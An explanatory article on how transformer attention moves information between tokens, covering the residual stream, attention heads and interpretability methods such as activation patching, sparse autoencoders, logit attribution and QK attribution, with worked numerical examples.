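# How transformers move information between tokens: self-attention, the residual stream, and what interpretability research has found

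## What a transformer computes and where tokens exchange information

A transformer is a neural network that processes a text as a row of vectors, one for each piece of the text. Most major language models are transformers. Given a text, they compute a score for every possible next piece, and software generates prose by picking one, appending it and running the model again. Attention layers move information from one vector to another, while the rest of the network processes each vector separately. A model can continue "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" only if information about the Colosseum reaches the vector for "in", which the model uses to predict the next piece. The model learns to make this transfer during training, which sets billions of numbers in the network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse engineer trained networks by working out what those numbers do.

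### Origin

Attention began as a way to improve machine translation. The neural translation systems of 2014 used recurrent networks, which process words one at a time and carry a state vector forward at each step. An encoder compressed the source sentence into one vector of fixed length, a decoder produced the translation from it, and quality dropped quickly as sentences grew longer. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, instead kept a vector for every source word. Before each output word, their decoder took a weighted average of those vectors, with weights from a small network that learned to score how well each source word matched the decoder's current state. With training sentences of up to 50 words, this model scored 26.75 on BLEU (a measure of overlap with human translations) over the full English-to-French test set,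 compared with 17.82 for the same kind of system without attention. Luong and colleagues later replaced the small scoring network with a simple product of vectors, which requires less computation, according to *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026).

Recurrence remained until *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) dropped it, mostly because it is sequential. A recurrent network has to finish word 99 before it can start word 100, and a signal from the first word to the last passes through every state in between. In self-attention, the positions of a sequence read directly from one another, so any two are one step apart and the hardware can compute all positions at once. However, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the sequence length, and linear and sparse variants of attention try to reduce that number. The paper's larger model scored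 28.4 BLEU on English-to-German translation after training for three and a half days on eight graphics processors, more than two points above the best earlier result. The paper also suggested, as a side benefit, that attention might make models easier to interpret, since individual heads appeared to perform different tasks.

### From text to next-token scores

The original 2017 transformer had an encoder and a decoder. Most language models since then keep only the decoder. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes the decoder-only design used in the Llama family of open models, which strongly influenced the design of later models such as Qwen and Mistral.

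A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which had about 50,000 entries in the small models that *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic, 2021) analyzes. Tokens don't always match words. For example, " Ralph" with a leading space may be one token, while "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph splits into "R" and "alph". An embedding table then maps each token to a vector, which had 512 entries in the original Transformer and can have tens of thousands in large models. From then on, the model keeps one vector per position, and every layer adds to it. This running vector is called the residual stream.

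Attention layers and MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron, also known as feed-forward layers) then alternate, 96 of each in GPT-3. Both kinds follow the same rule:

H_new = H + F(RMSNorm(H))

Here H is a table with one row per token, and F is the attention or MLP computation. RMSNorm rescales each row to the same length, the square root of the number of entries, without changing its direction. (A learned scale for each entry can be folded into the next weight matrix.) The layer applies F to this rescaled copy and adds the result to the original row. The 2017 design instead normalised the running sum itself, after each addition.

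An MLP layer multiplies each position's vector separately by a matrix that makes it wider, typically by three or four times, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original width. It uses the same weights at every position. After the last layer, one more normalisation and a final matrix turn each position's vector into logits, one for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax function then converts the logits to probabilities, which are positive and sum to one.

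The output therefore contains a next-token prediction at every position, and the model is trained on all of these predictions in a single pass over a passage. Without a restriction, the model could copy the answers from its input, because the token it has to predict at position 5 is already there at position 6. A causal mask prevents this by letting each position read only from itself and earlier positions. The mask is no disadvantage when the model generates text, since the later tokens do not exist yet, but it means that information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. For example, the vector at "bank" is the same at every layer in "The bank of the river" and "The bank of England", so the model can only distinguish the two meanings at a later position.

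Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions. The embedding table, normalisation, MLP layers and final matrix all operate on one row at a time. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a "zero-layer" transformer, which has only an embedding and a final matrix. At best, this model can approximate how often one token follows another, for instance that "Obama" often comes after "Barack". However many MLP layers were added, it would still give "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" the same continuation, because both end in the same token. In their course notes, *Formulation*, Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024) describe attention as communication between the residual streams of different tokens.

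### One attention head

An attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel, each with its own weight matrices. Here xᵢ denotes the normalised vector at position i. A head computes its output at that position in five steps.

1. Three learned matrices project every vector down to the head's smaller dimension d, giving a query qᵢ = xᵢW_Q, a key kᵢ = xᵢW_K and a value vᵢ = xᵢW_V.
2. The attention score of position j for position i is sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d. The causal mask sets the score to −∞ wherever j comes after i.
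3. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights: aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ). They are all between 0 and 1, and for each i they sum to one.
4. The head adds up the values in those proportions: rᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ.
5. An output matrix brings the result back to full width, rᵢW_O, and the layer adds it to the residual stream at position i.

A head "reads" position j, or "attends" to it, when aᵢⱼ is large. The query and key only determine the weights, and the value is the information that moves between positions.

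Suppose a head's queries and keys have four dimensions, and the dot products of the third token's query with the keys of tokens one, two and three are 4, 0 and 2. Dividing by √4 gives scores of 2, 0 and 1. Their exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 2.72, which sum to 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. If the values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), kept to two dimensions for simplicity, the weighted sum is about (0.91, 0.33). This is mostly the first token's value, with a fair amount of the third's. A fourth token would contribute nothing, because its score would be masked to −∞, whose exponential is zero.

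Without the division by √d, the scores 4, 0 and 2 would have given much more lopsided weights of 0.87, 0.02 and 0.12. The effect gets worse as heads get wider. Vaswani and colleagues note that if the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. They suspected that a softmax over large scores leaves almost no gradient to learn from. With d = 64, scores would typically be around 8 in size, and dividing by √64 = 8 brings them back to about 1.

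The attention formula does not include distance or word order. Llama models add this information by rotating queries and keys according to their position, a method called rotary position encoding.

The original Transformer had eight heads of 64 dimensions in each attention layer, which together took about as much computation as one head of 512. The head in the example delivers one blend of three values, but with several heads, a position can collect different information from different places without averaging it all together. Vaswani and colleagues wrote the last step as joining the eight results end to end and multiplying by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is the same as giving each head its own block of that matrix and adding up the eight products. The second form is slower to run but much easier to analyze, because each head's contribution is a separate term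 in a sum that a researcher can measure or remove on its own.

### Tools for finding out what a part does

**Ablation** means replacing a component's output with zeros, or with its average over a dataset, and measuring how much worse the model does. The average is a slightly better choice, since zero has no special meaning inside the network. Both methods are imprecise because they remove everything the component contributes. A head that matters for English grammar will look important for a question about landmarks if the question is in English.

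**Activation patching** avoids this by using a second prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its internal activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one component's output with the saved version. If the logits shift from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Whatever the two prompts share, such as the language or the fact that the answer is a place, stays constant, so patching can't detect components that handle only the shared information.

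The direction of a patch also determines what it tests. In Heimersheim and Nanda's terms, *noising* puts an activation from an altered prompt into a normal run to test whether a component is necessary. *Denoising* puts a normal activation into an altered run to test whether the component is sufficient. In their invented example, a circuit completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using a head that copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a neuron there that responds to the two words together. Noising the head breaks the completion. If random words replace both "Nobel" and "Peace", denoising the head alone doesn't restore the completion, because "Peace" is still missing.

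Redundancy produces the opposite error, making a head look less important than it is. In some models, when a researcher disables the main head, backup heads take over part of its job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup restored about 70 per cent of the lost effect. Conclusions can also depend on the metric and on how the researcher alters the prompt, as *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports from tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters.

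Patching a whole head or layer doesn't show what its output vector contains. A **feature** is a direction in a model's activations that represents something identifiable, such as the current token being a first name. The further the activation extends along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things rather than to one feature each. The usual explanation is **superposition**, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons or dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. The overlap between these directions causes some interference between features, and researchers can't identify the features by examining a vector one entry at a time.

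A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) is an attempt to undo superposition. It is a small separate network that rewrites an activation x as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, give the standard form:

a = σ(xW_enc + b_enc), x̂ = aW_dec + b_dec

Here σ is a nonlinearity, the entries of a measure how active each feature is, and the rows of W_dec are the feature directions. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction x̂, and the second penalises activity in a, which pushes most of its entries to zero. Dictionaries usually have 16 to 128 times as many entries as the activation has dimensions, so a vector of 4,096 numbers gets at least 65,536 candidate features. Zhang and colleagues list several known faults. Some entries never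 activate, broad features can absorb narrower ones, and the reconstruction is imperfect, with errors that may build up when x̂ replaces x in the running model. An SAE's features are therefore hypotheses about what the activation contains, which researchers still have to test by intervening on the model.

### Why a head read a position, and what reading it changed

The formula for a head splits into two parts that share no parameters. W_Q and W_K determine which tokens the head reads from, and W_V and W_O determine what it passes on from them. In the worked example, replacing the first token's value (1, 0) with (0, 0) changes the sum to (0.24, 0.33) but leaves the attention weights at 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. Elhage and colleagues propose a thought experiment in which a model is run once to record all its attention weights, then run again with those weights frozen. In their simplified models,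 which have no MLP layers and ignore normalisation, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, so the only nonlinearity is in how the attention weights are computed.

Knowing how a head's reading of a certain position affected the model's output may not explain why the head read that position. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. After reading "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts that the next word is "Sally". The group's earlier method traced the influence of one feature on another with the attention weights frozen, and it showed a strong link from the first "Sally" to the prediction. That link is correct but explains almost nothing, because it doesn't show why the heads read "Sally" and not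 some other word. The researchers report that this omission made the method uninformative for many prompts. They then broke attention scores down into pairs of features, one at the reading position and one at the position it reads. A more recent paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, still describes the field as short of tools for explaining why a model attends to a particular token.

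## The residual stream as a running sum

In the standard design, layers only add to the residual stream and never overwrite it. (Some newer designs replace the plain sum with learned mixing over depth.) After the last layer, the vector at a position is therefore the token's embedding plus everything the layers added there:

h = e + Σₗ (Σₖ oₗₖ + mₗ)

Here e is the embedding, oₗₖ is the output of head k in layer l, and mₗ is the output of that layer's MLP. With 12 layers of 12 heads, the sum has 157 terms: one embedding, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs. Elhage and colleagues call the stream a communication channel because it does no processing and all layers communicate through it. Layer 9 receives the sum so far, which still includes layer 1's output, and multiplies it by its own weights to extract what it uses.

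The terms in the sum are the values from a single forward pass. The output of a head in layer 8 depends on what layers 1 to 7 added, so changing one term would usually change many of the later ones.

### Splitting a logit by component

The model computes the logit of a token t as the dot product of the final normalised vector with that token's output vector uₜ, which is one column of the final matrix. A dot product with a sum is a sum of dot products, so

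logitₜ = (e·uₜ + Σₗ Σₖ oₗₖ·uₜ + Σₗ mₗ·uₜ) / ρ

where ρ is the root mean square of the entries of h, the number by which RMSNorm divides. Each term is one component's direct contribution to the logit, and researchers call this accounting direct logit attribution.

A component that raises every logit equally doesn't change the softmax probabilities, but it would still be credited with a contribution. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, correct for this by subtracting the average output vector of the whole vocabulary from uₜ. When there is an obvious wrong answer, they subtract its output vector instead, which divides the difference between the two answers' logits among the components.

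In a made-up example, a model with a two-dimensional residual stream receives the prompt "The Colosseum is in". The output vector for "Rome" minus the one for "Paris" is (2, −1).

| Component | Output at "in" | Product with (2, −1) | Divided by ρ = 4.53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 2) | 0 | 0 |
| Head A | (3, 1) | 5 | 1.10 |
| Head B | (−1, 1) | −3 | −0.66 |
| MLP layer | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.22 |
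| Sum | (4, 5) | 3 | 0.66 |

The model gives "Rome" a logit 0.66 higher than "Paris", which makes "Rome" about 1.9 times as likely. Head A increases this difference and head B reduces it.

The method counts only direct effects. If a head brings the word "Colosseum" to the last position and an MLP layer there turns it into "Rome", the method credits the MLP layer. A head that acts at an earlier position gets no credit, because its output isn't part of the last position's sum.

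A large contribution can also be irrelevant to the task. Chen and colleagues extended direct logit attribution by passing each component's credit back to the components that fed it. They tested this on GPT-2 small (2019), using sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to" and control sentences in which no name repeats. Earlier patching experiments had identified the heads that matter for this task. In layers 2 to 6, those heads were among the main contributors 30 to 70 percentage points less often on the control sentences, while other components dropped by at most 19 points. Components in the first layer ranked high on both sets. The researchers suspect that these components act like a constant bias, which the task sentences alone would not have shown.

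### Reading, writing and erasing

A head has few dimensions compared with the stream. The small models of Elhage and colleagues typically have 12 heads of 64 dimensions and a stream of 768. When such a head computes a value, it projects 768 numbers down to 64, so the stream can change in at least 704 independent directions without changing the value. Its queries and keys are also projections down to 64 dimensions, but they may read other directions. The head's output lies in a subspace of at most 64 dimensions because it is a combination of the output matrix's 64 rows. In large models, a head can be as small as a hundredth of the stream's width.

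Two heads can therefore use the same stream without affecting each other. A researcher can check whether a later head can receive what an earlier one wrote by multiplying the earlier head's output matrix by the later head's query, key or value matrix. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights because they act like a direct connection between layers that may be far apart. If the product is zero, nothing the first head writes reaches the second by that route.

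The individual entries of the stream have no special role in this. If someone rotated the stream and all the matrices that read and write it, the model's behaviour would stay the same. (Trained models nevertheless put extremely large values, known as massive activations, in a few entries.)

The residual stream has limited space, though. Twelve heads of 64 dimensions each would completely fill a 768-dimensional stream without overlapping, but a 12-layer model with 12 heads per layer has 144 heads, and its MLP layers need room too. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and the later layers contain as many again. Any information the earlier layers pass to the later ones has to fit in the stream.

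Information stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it by reading it and writing its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this in some MLP neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights. They also found attention heads that mostly attend to their own position and write something close to the negative of what they read there. They interpret these findings cautiously, since the components may delete information only under certain conditions.

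Exact erasure would be difficult because a component reads a normalised copy of the residual stream. A feature of strength 4 has strength 4/ρ in that copy, and the divisor ρ varies from token to token while the component's weights are fixed. Erasure also complicates direct logit attribution. If one head adds 5 to a logit and a later head subtracts 5, both look important even though their contributions cancel.

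### Counting the routes

The 144 head outputs in the sum can be broken down further, because each depends on earlier outputs. In an attention-only model with frozen attention weights and no normalisation, every layer is linear, so the whole computation can be expanded into a sum of routes from the embeddings to the final vector. At each layer, a route either passes through one of the 12 heads or stays in the stream, which gives 13 options. Over 12 layers there are 13¹² routes, or about 23 trillion. One route skips every head, 144 use a single head, and 9,504 use two. This count leaves out the choice of positions that each head reads from and the ways earlier heads influence later attention weights.

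Perhaps few of these routes matter. Elhage and colleagues tested this on a two-layer attention-only model by freezing the attention weights and running it repeatedly. In the first run, they saved every head's output without adding it to the stream. In the next, they added the saved outputs in place of the new ones, so that information could pass through one head but not two. Routes through two heads in succession improved the model's predictions very little. The researchers speculated that such routes might matter more in larger models.

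MLP layers don't allow this expansion, because their nonlinear function can't be distributed over a sum.

### Where the linear picture fails

Normalisation is the first obstacle. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries, but that step is linear and can be folded into the next weight matrix, like the learned scale. The remaining step, division by ρ, scales every term equally, so the shares within one run add up correctly. But ρ depends on all the terms together, so removing one term changes the scaling of the rest. In the example above, removing head A should lower the logit difference from 0.66 to −0.44 according to the table. However, the removal leaves a sum of (1, 4), which reduces ρ to 2.92 and makes the difference −0.69. Chen and colleagues accept this error and treat the divisor as a constant, so they call their decomposition "marginal rather than exact". Elhage and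 colleagues add that routes through different layers are hard to compare, because each layer divides by a different number.

The approximation still predicts quite a lot. Chen and colleagues used ordinary runs of Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters to estimate how strongly each component's output affected later attention scores and MLP inputs. They then subtracted that output from what the later attention or MLP layers received and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Among components in the same layer, the rank correlation between the estimated effect and the drop in performance was between 0.72 and 0.96. This is good evidence that additive accounting can rank components, but weaker evidence that it can measure the size of their effects.

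Under superposition, feature directions can overlap slightly, so their subspaces are not fully separate channels. If two feature directions have a cosine of 0.1, a head that reads along one also picks up a tenth of the other, and a strong feature can obscure a weak one.

A position deep in the model no longer represents only its own token, because attention layers have added information from earlier tokens. This is partly why Elhage and colleagues prefer "residual stream" to the older name "embedding". For example, a head in layer 20 that attends to a comma may be collecting information about the whole preceding clause. Its attention weights show which position it attends to, but not which words the information came from.

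### The J-space

Researchers can also decode the sum before it is complete. The LessWrong user Nostalgebraist proposed the logit lens, which applies the final matrix to the stream at an intermediate layer, as if the remaining layers added nothing. It works well near the end of a model and poorly in earlier layers.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for the missing layers. For each layer l they calculated how a small change in the stream at one position would change the final vector at that position and all later ones. They averaged these derivatives over positions and a thousand prompts to get a single matrix Jₗ, known as a Jacobian. Their "J-lens" then computes

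lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(Jₗh))

where W_U is the final matrix. With Jₗ set to the identity, this is the logit lens. The output is a ranking of the tokens that a vector like h tends to make the model produce, now or later in the text.

The J-lens assigns every vocabulary token a direction in the stream at each layer. The J-space is the set of vectors that can be built by adding a few of these directions, usually at most 25, with positive weights. It is not a reserved block of dimensions, because there are more tokens than dimensions and the directions spread over most of the stream. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the 2025 Anthropic model that was the study's main subject, the J-lens gave meaningful readouts from about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through the layers. The J-space part never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the stream's variance.

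The readouts often include concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the middle layers showed "spider". When the researchers swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions without changing the rest of the vector, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 such two-step questions, the swap produced the intended new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17 per cent of the network's depth. This suggests that the model first represents the animal and then computes the number, rather than that the "spider" direction simply contains some "8".

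A further experiment tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the stream. The researchers found a direction for each intermediate concept without using the lens, then split it into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the variance but changed the answer as intended on 61 per cent of 90 prompts. The remainder did so on 28 per cent, and on only 6 per cent when the researchers also held the concept's J-space part fixed. A component's share of the sum is therefore a poor guide to its effect on the answer.

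Other tasks barely depend on the J-space. When the model was given a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" made it name French as the language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. Removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position, over a wide band of layers, reduced performance on two-step reasoning to near zero but barely affected sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions. Anthropic also says that fluent speech and correct grammar don't need the J-space.

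Some attention heads seem to specialise in carrying this content between positions. Gurnee and colleagues used the weights to select the 1 per cent of heads in the middle layers that copied J-lens directions most strongly and faithfully. Disabling them changed the model's top prediction at only 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent for randomly chosen heads. In a separate test, the researchers inserted a concept into the stream while the model read a prompt, then asked the model what it detected. Disabling the selected heads reduced the rate of correct reports from 54 to 9 per cent, but disabling random heads did not reduce it.

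The name "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences, and they don't claim that a transformer has the full architecture the theory describes. They also don't claim that all of a model's planning passes through the J-space, so monitoring it could miss harmful behaviour. The lens is incomplete. It only has directions for single tokens, some readouts make no sense, and the lack of content in early layers may be a fault of the method. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's closed models, although Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open one. The researchers also haven't found the mechanism that determines which information enters the J-space.

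## How a head chooses which tokens to read

A head's attention score depends on two vectors: the one at the reading position i and the one at position j, which it may read. Substituting the definitions of the query and the key into the formula for the score gives

sᵢⱼ = (xᵢW_Q) · (xⱼW_K) / √d = xᵢ Ω xⱼᵀ / √d, with Ω = W_Q W_Kᵀ

Ω is the head's QK matrix. In a model with a 768-dimensional stream and 64-dimensional heads, Ω is 768 by 768, but its rank is at most 64 because queries and keys have only 64 entries. W_Q and W_K affect the score only through their product, Ω, so researchers usually study Ω instead of the two matrices separately. Ω doesn't have to be symmetric, so a head can give a high score when a verb reads a noun and a low score when a noun reads a verb.

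The score is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each vector when the other is fixed. Both vectors are sums, so the score expands into a sum of terms, each pairing one part of the reading position's vector with one part of the other position's vector.

### Scores as sums over pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues use this expansion to explain individual scores and call it QK attribution. They train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at each layer, which lets them write the vector at position i as

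xᵢ = Σₐ fₐ(i)vₐ + b + e(i)

where fₐ(i) is the strength of feature a at that position, vₐ is its direction, b is the autoencoder's bias and e(i) is the part it fails to reconstruct. The score then becomes

√d · sᵢⱼ = Σₐ Σ_c fₐ(i) f_c(j) (vₐ Ω v_cᵀ) + terms that contain b or e

The number vₐΩv_cᵀ measures how much the head raises or lowers the score when feature a is on the query side and feature c is on the key side. It is computed from the weights, while the strength of each feature depends on the text. With 50 active features on each side, there are 2,500 feature pairs and 204 terms that involve a bias or an error, so researchers sort the terms by size and read the largest. The terms add up to the score exactly, but if the error terms are large, the interpretable terms leave much of the score unexplained. The feature directions also have to pass through a linearised version of normalisation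 first, which is another approximation.

For example, suppose the query comes from "yellow" and the key from "banana", and ignore the division by √d. The query side has a "yellow" feature of strength 3 and a "colour word" feature of strength 1, and the key side has a "banana" feature of strength 2 and a "noun" feature of strength 1. If the weights are 0.5 for yellow–banana, 0.1 for yellow–noun, 0.2 for colour–banana and −0.1 for colour–noun, multiplying each weight by the strengths of its two features gives 3, 0.3, 0.4 and −0.1, which add up to a score of 3.6. If "red" replaces "yellow", with a weight of −0.5 for red–banana and the other numbers unchanged, the score drops to −2.4.

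Kamath and colleagues found heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku whose scores depend on whether a stated property fits an object. They asked the model to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" and to the same question with "red". They had expected the model to work out the banana's colour before comparing it with the stated one, but they found no clear evidence of that step. One set of heads, which they call concordance heads, had higher scores when the colour matched the fruit, and another set, the discordance heads, had higher scores when it didn't. In the "yellow" prompt, the researchers strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" one on the query side of these heads only. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23", using a feature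 for numbers five apart.

Another test used a French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit" (small). When the researchers suppressed "opposite" features on the query side of the relevant heads, the model stopped answering "grand" and produced synonyms of "petit" instead. These interventions are good evidence that the listed features influence where the heads attend. However, they cover only a few prompts, and the researchers don't expect the role a head plays on one prompt to be its only role.

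An attention score can also combine several unrelated matches. When the aunt in the earlier "Aunt Sally" prompt becomes "Aunt Mary Sue", the heads that retrieve "Sue" match "Mary" in the query with "token after Mary" in the key. They also match features for the name of an aunt or uncle in both the query and the key. The cross terms between these two matches are weak. The query-side bias adds a general preference for names, whatever the current token is.

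### Only differences between scores matter

Explaining a high score is not the same as explaining attention, because the softmax compares every score with the others. For any two positions j and m,

aᵢⱼ / aᵢₘ = exp(sᵢⱼ − sᵢₘ)

As with logits, adding the same number to every score doesn't change the weights. In the example from the first section, scores of 2, 0 and 1 gave weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. If the third score rises from 1 to 4, the first token's weight falls to 0.12, although its own score and list of feature pairs haven't changed.

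Some large terms in a QK attribution may therefore have no effect on where the head attends. In a plain attention layer, a term that pairs a query feature with the key-side bias is the same at every key position, so it cancels out in the softmax. A term that pairs the query-side bias with a key feature does affect attention, because the key feature is present at some positions and absent at others.

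Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, handle the competition by explaining a different quantity. Their poster, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, defines the *relative attention* of a token as its score minus the average score of all the other tokens the head could read. For the first token in the example, that is 2 − (0 + 1)/2 = 1.5. Relative attention is linear in the scores, so it still splits into a sum of contributions. It is also positive whenever a token gets more than an equal share of attention. (A token with more than an equal share has an exponential above the average exponential, and the average exponential is never below the exponential of the average score.)

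The converse doesn't hold, because a token can have high relative attention and still get little weight. With scores of 2, 4 and −6, the first token's relative attention is 3, twice as high as before, but its weight is only 0.12. The third token's very low score pulls down the average of the other two scores, which hides the high score of the second token, where most of the attention goes.

Another approach applies the softmax to the features themselves. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) scores every feature as a query against every feature as a key, then normalises across the keys, on the grounds that raw scores can't show which key wins. This gives the share of attention one feature would give another if the whole dictionary were competing, but only a few of those features are present in an actual text.

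### Finding the directions without a feature dictionary

QK attribution is limited by the quality of the autoencoder that supplies the features. Two other methods look for the relevant directions in the head itself.

In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues begin with a feature that the researcher has already chosen, such as "belongs to the category the question asks about". For each query q they take a key k⁺ that matches it in this feature and a key k⁻ that doesn't, with everything else held the same as far as possible. Then they calculate

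ΔC = E[q k⁺ᵀ] − E[q k⁻ᵀ]

where E is the average over many examples. Whatever the two kinds of key have in common cancels. A singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of pairs of directions with a strength for each pair, then gives the directions that carry the feature in the queries and the keys. The number of pairs needed to cover 99 per cent of the matrix (measured by its squared entries) is the feature's estimated number of dimensions.

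The first test of the method used small attention heads trained to find one of 16 items using two hidden variables, so the right answer was known. The method recovered the number of dimensions of both variables when the head had enough dimensions to hold them together. When it didn't, the head stored the variables in overlapping directions and the estimate failed. Swapping two keys' coordinates along the recovered directions moved all the attention from one item to the other, while swapping them along the same number of random directions moved much less.

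In Llama 3.1-8B, the researchers studied heads that pick out the members of a category from a list, such as the fruits. Each of five categories took up a single dimension. Swapping coordinates in the resulting five-dimensional space shifted attention from a fruit to an animal, for example, far more effectively than swaps in a random space, but it did not shift all of it. Something else in the queries and keys also affected where the heads attended. The method can measure this gap because projecting a query onto the known directions splits each attention score into an explained part and a remainder. In one example about objects in boxes, the two known features left part of the score unexplained. The method's main weakness is that researchers have to know which feature to look for.

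The other method decomposes Ω directly:

xᵢ Ω xⱼᵀ = Σₖ (xᵢ · uₖ) σₖ (vₖ · xⱼ)

Each term is large only if the reading position's vector extends along uₖ and the other position's vector along vₖ. A 64-dimensional head has at most 64 such terms, so a researcher can examine them all without training anything or choosing a feature in advance. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024) found that a few of these singular vectors often carried the signals between heads in GPT-2 small. There was no obvious reason to expect this, since singular vectors are at right angles to one another by definition and a model's features don't have to be.

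In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) looked for a reason in a toy model with 20 features in 10 dimensions. They trained its one head to attend when a certain feature was in the query and another was in the key. After training, Ω had one large singular value, and its two singular vectors pointed along those two features. They prove that this alignment is exact when features spread evenly in all directions, and approximate when the interference between features is small enough. With several feature pairs, training also made the relevant features nearly perpendicular, because this reduces interference when the model reconstructs its input.

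In a real model, nobody knows the true features, so the researchers tested a consequence of the theory. If singular vectors align with features, a few of the terms in the sum should account for most of the relative attention. They looked at heads in Pythia-160M that earlier work had linked to the "Alice and Bob" task from the previous section. One to four terms were usually enough, and the number fell during training. The effect disappeared when they randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values, so it doesn't come just from a few large singular values of Ω. The largest contributions often came from some of the smallest singular values.

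This control is convincing, but the test has two limits. The count stops once the chosen terms reach the total, so it can leave out large negative terms that other positive terms offset. Sparse sums also don't prove that each direction has a meaning, because a singular vector might instead align with a direction that many features share.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) examined what these directions mean and replaced relative attention with the real softmax weight. Its method, ACC++, splits the vector at a position by the component that wrote it and by singular direction. It estimates how much each piece contributed to the attention weight, then removes pieces, starting with the largest, until the weight falls below a threshold. On the "Alice and Bob" task in GPT-2 small, this reduced the average traced circuit from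 639 connections to 154, and in Gemma-2 2B from 7,086 to 215. Many connections in the older traces were apparently unnecessary to explain the attention.

The researchers then had a language model describe each signal from the texts where it was strongest, and had a judge model check the description on other texts. A description passed if the judge accepted it significantly more often on strongly activating texts than on random ones. This is a lenient test, and descriptions passed it for 63 per cent of signals in GPT-2 small, 50 per cent in Pythia-160M and 31 per cent in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models.

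ACC++ also showed that one head can use different features to find the right token. In "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", a head in GPT-2 small finds "Kelly" through a feature that the labelling model described as "second item in a parallel pair". When the right name comes first, as in "Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", that feature doesn't help and the same head relies on more general features of sentence structure, so an explanation based on one word order would be wrong for the other.

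*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes W_Q and W_K separately into many simple pieces, trained so that only a few are needed for any one input. In a language model with 67 million parameters, one query piece responds to certain forms of verbs like "is". Together with a particular key piece, it detects such a verb occurring with "it". Most of the pieces span several heads, which the singular vectors of one head's Ω cannot show.

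### A head that avoids matching places

Anthropic's *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) combines several of these approaches in an interactive tool for studying one head over a wide range of texts. The paper uses the tool on a head in the middle layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku that mostly attends between places, people and teams. The head's behaviour was hard to explain. It attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team he is best known for. In a sentence written to test the head, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi but not to Modrić, who, unlike Messi, played for Real Madrid.

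The researchers suspected that the head attended to the item that didn't belong. They generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in the same country, although one was foreign. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the country token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. If the head's attention didn't depend on the cities' countries, this would happen about 20 per cent of the time.

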